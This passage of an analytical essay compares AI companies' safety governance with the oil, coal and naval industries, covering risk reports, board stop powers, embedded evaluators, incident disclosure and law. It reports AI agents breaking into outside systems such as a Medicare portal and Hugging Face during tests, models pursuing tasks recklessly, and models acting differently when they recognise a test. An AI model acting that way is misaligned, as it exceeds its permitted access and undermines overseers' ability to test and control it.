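Anthropic has also tightened its reporting, and now publishes risk reports and lets METR criticize them. When METR (2026) reviewed the February report, it agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". In the August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, according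 to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Such an admission is harder to find in BP's files from before 2005.

It is uncertain whether any framework has yet led a company to hold back an important release. In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a written question and answer, the MP David Reed referred to Anthropic's decision "to pause the release of its next frontier AI model". The minister who replied did not confirm that Anthropic had made such a decision. If Anthropic did pause a release because of its threshold, that would be strong evidence that a framework can override commercial interest.

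### Who can overrule the chief executive

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. A holding company owned by the seven founders has a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the founders lose this vote once the holding company has had fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

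This arrangement protects Amodei from shareholders who might object to an expensive pause. It also prevents shareholders from forcing him to be more careful if he changes his mind. Only the directors, most of whom the trust elects, could do that, and neither the trust nor the board is publicly known to have stopped a product. Massey's directors could have removed Blankenship at any time, but 29 miners had died before they recommended that he leave.

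OpenAI's structure gives more explicit powers to a nonprofit. Delaware's attorney general announced the conditions for the company's reorganization in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. The foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a release even if OpenAI's framework would allow it. OpenAI accepted these conditions from a state official, so its executives can't drop them as easily as they could an internal policy.

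The committee resembles the independent offices in the Navy's SUBSAFE program more closely than anything else at the five companies, but it is not publicly known to have halted anything. At the time of the reorganization, nearly all the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the business, so the two boards were not very independent of each other.

In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, as the board was then made up, used their greatest power and dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Almost all the employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. They had not accused him of any particular safety violation, so the episode was not a clear test of stop authority. But it showed that a board may be unable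 to use a legal power when the staff and investors it depends on refuse to go along.

### Outside assessors

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Evaluators who see only a finished model can miss a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

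Anthropic opened its offices to six METR employees. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or competitors. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements as pilots.

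| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad access to internal tools and data | A separate agreed subject for each assessor |
| Time | Eleven weeks for the first published assessment | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Talking to staff | About 15 interviews in the first assessment | Apollo can talk freely only to pre-approved employees |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
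| Explaining the limits | METR can disclose that redactions affected its findings | Apollo and Transluce can do the same |

Apollo is investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce is checking the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's arrangement resembles contract work.

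OpenAI's restrictions go beyond redaction. Apollo can't publish anything it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

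Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which might show what worried employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The company also said that it expects to deepen the relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

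One of OpenAI's terms is better than anything BP had before Texas City. The Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, so the people who can halt a release will not depend on a summary by the managers whose work Transluce is assessing.

METR's right to publish about Anthropic was tested two weeks before the largest initial public offering on record, when METR published an unwelcome judgment of the company's August report. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers could not check METR's conclusion.

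The British Parliament has tried to bind Anthropic to its words. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business and science committee, asked the company for the full METR report. On December 4 White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused for the company, saying the missing information could speed up other developers. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. The same day, Byrne (2026), in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a company can keep a secret from competitors and still share it with a parliamentary committee. His request is difficult to refuse on the grounds White gave, unless Anthropic doubts that Parliament can keep the report confidential.

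The deeper objection is that the company can dismiss its assessors whenever it wants. Amodei compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges adds that METR's staff is too small and has close social ties to AI companies, which METR itself discloses. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its first assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, while Anthropic was spending billions of dollars a quarter on computing.

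A company may also accept one assessor and refuse another. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

### Reporting bad news

Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its AI agents. Most dated from May or June, so the public heard about them months late. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the government didn't learn of it until September. Information Age reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

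Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which a Claude model broke into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic also faulted the models, judging that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

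OpenAI may have nineteen cases against four because it ran more agents, looked harder or counted smaller events, rather than because its models are more dangerous. A rising count of leaks at a refinery can likewise reflect better reporting. Judged by case counts, a company that published nothing would look safest. The delay between an incident and its disclosure is the more useful comparison. Three months for the Medicare breach is poor by that standard, given that Paul O'Neill's managers at Alcoa had 24 hours to tell him about an injury.

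There was no general rule like O'Neill's. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the British AI minister, House of Commons committee chair Chi Onwurah asked what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law defines these incidents mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and loss of control, so it may not cover a break-in with minor effects.

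Employees are another source of bad news, if they can speak without risking their money or jobs. In May 2024 Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologized, and OpenAI dropped the condition. The arrangement resembled Massey's contracts, under which miners who quit early had to repay bonuses. California's law now forbids large developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger, if assessing safety risks is part of their job. An engineer in another department who notices the same danger may have less protection.

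### Laws

European law gives outsiders the strongest formal powers over AI companies. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, whatever its intended use.

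Three percent of annual revenue is about 11 days' worth. A company could treat that as a cost of doing business, as Massey treated its fines. Losing the European market would be much more expensive, just as orders to close part of a mine worried Massey more than citations did. The Commission has not yet used either power against a leading American company. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their agents had hacked other systems. The Next Web has reported that some lawyers think the law's exemption for research covers the tests involved.

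The United States has no comparable law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government see top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, officials used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. This is the clearest case so far of an outsider stopping an AI company from selling a product. One view described in Lawfare is that the result is a licensing system in practice.

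A system like this can stop a company quickly, but nobody can check whether it treats companies alike. In November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. On November 19 President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and the news site Transformer judged that strong legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

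California also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A $1 million fine would equal about eight minutes of sales for Anthropic, based on its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. The legal duty may still matter more than the amount, because prosecutors and investors can use it to hold a company to its published framework.

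Ordinary negligence law can have a similar effect without a new statute. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. The court found the lack of a receiver unreasonable, even though most tugboats had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. An AI company might likewise be negligent for skipping an inexpensive safeguard, even if its competitors skip it too. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force because judges can use them to decide what was reasonable. However, such a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a company that fears one has a reason to promise less in public.

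### Where the comparison with oil and coal fails

BP could count losses of containment, and engineers across the industry would have known roughly what the number meant. AI companies have no agreed equivalent. They count "incidents" by their own definitions, and most established benchmarks measure what a model can do, not how safely a company runs it. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, a problem that pipe inspectors don't face.

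AI also has a short accident record. The Navy could compare 16 submarines lost in 48 years with one lost in the next 40. Nobody can make such a comparison for AI that escapes human control, so estimates of the risk rest on argument and small incidents. Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear power a closer parallel to AI than most industries because one accident could exceed any company's ability to pay. They concede that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear compared with those of a nuclear accident.

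The victims differ too. Those who died at Upper Big Branch and Texas City worked there, and their colleagues had seen the loose coal dust and the overdue repairs. The people an AI catastrophe might kill mostly have no contact with the company and can't answer a survey about its safety climate. The Texas City refinery's own workers also had a union, though the miners at Upper Big Branch did not, and employers in many industries pay more for insurance when injuries rise. The public has only governments and courts to represent it. An AI executive also can't take on extra risk the way the Navy's designers do when they go to sea in the submarine, because everyone is already exposed to the risk of an AI catastrophe.

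Safety work is also easier to tell apart from production at a refinery than at an AI company, because safety equipment such as a flare makes no gasoline. Some AI safety work improves the product, which gives AI companies a commercial reason to fund it that BP lacked. They are likely to neglect the safety work that customers don't notice, such as testing models used only inside the company.

Some AI leaders also express more alarm than Browne did before 2005, and far more than Blankenship ever did, so they can't plausibly plead ignorance after an accident. But DuPont worried about safety for generations and still focused on the wrong risks at La Porte. An executive who fears a superhuman AI in five years may likewise pay too little attention to a misconfigured test this week.

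These differences weaken any lesson that depends on counting accidents. A bonus for a year without an AI catastrophe would be even less informative than BP's bonus for a year with few injuries. Bonuses for work that someone outside the project can check are more promising. They could depend, for example, on the share of internal AI use that is monitored or the repairs completed after an incident.

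The Navy's refusal to certify work without signed records also applies to AI companies, because it doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability. Altman's promise not to train or deploy a model without a credible safety case follows the same logic, but it would need someone as independent as the Navy's certifiers to judge what is credible.

The authority to stop work has to cover the stage when the work is dangerous. On BP's Macondo well, the strongest reviews ended when drilling began. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has its clearest power over releases, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.
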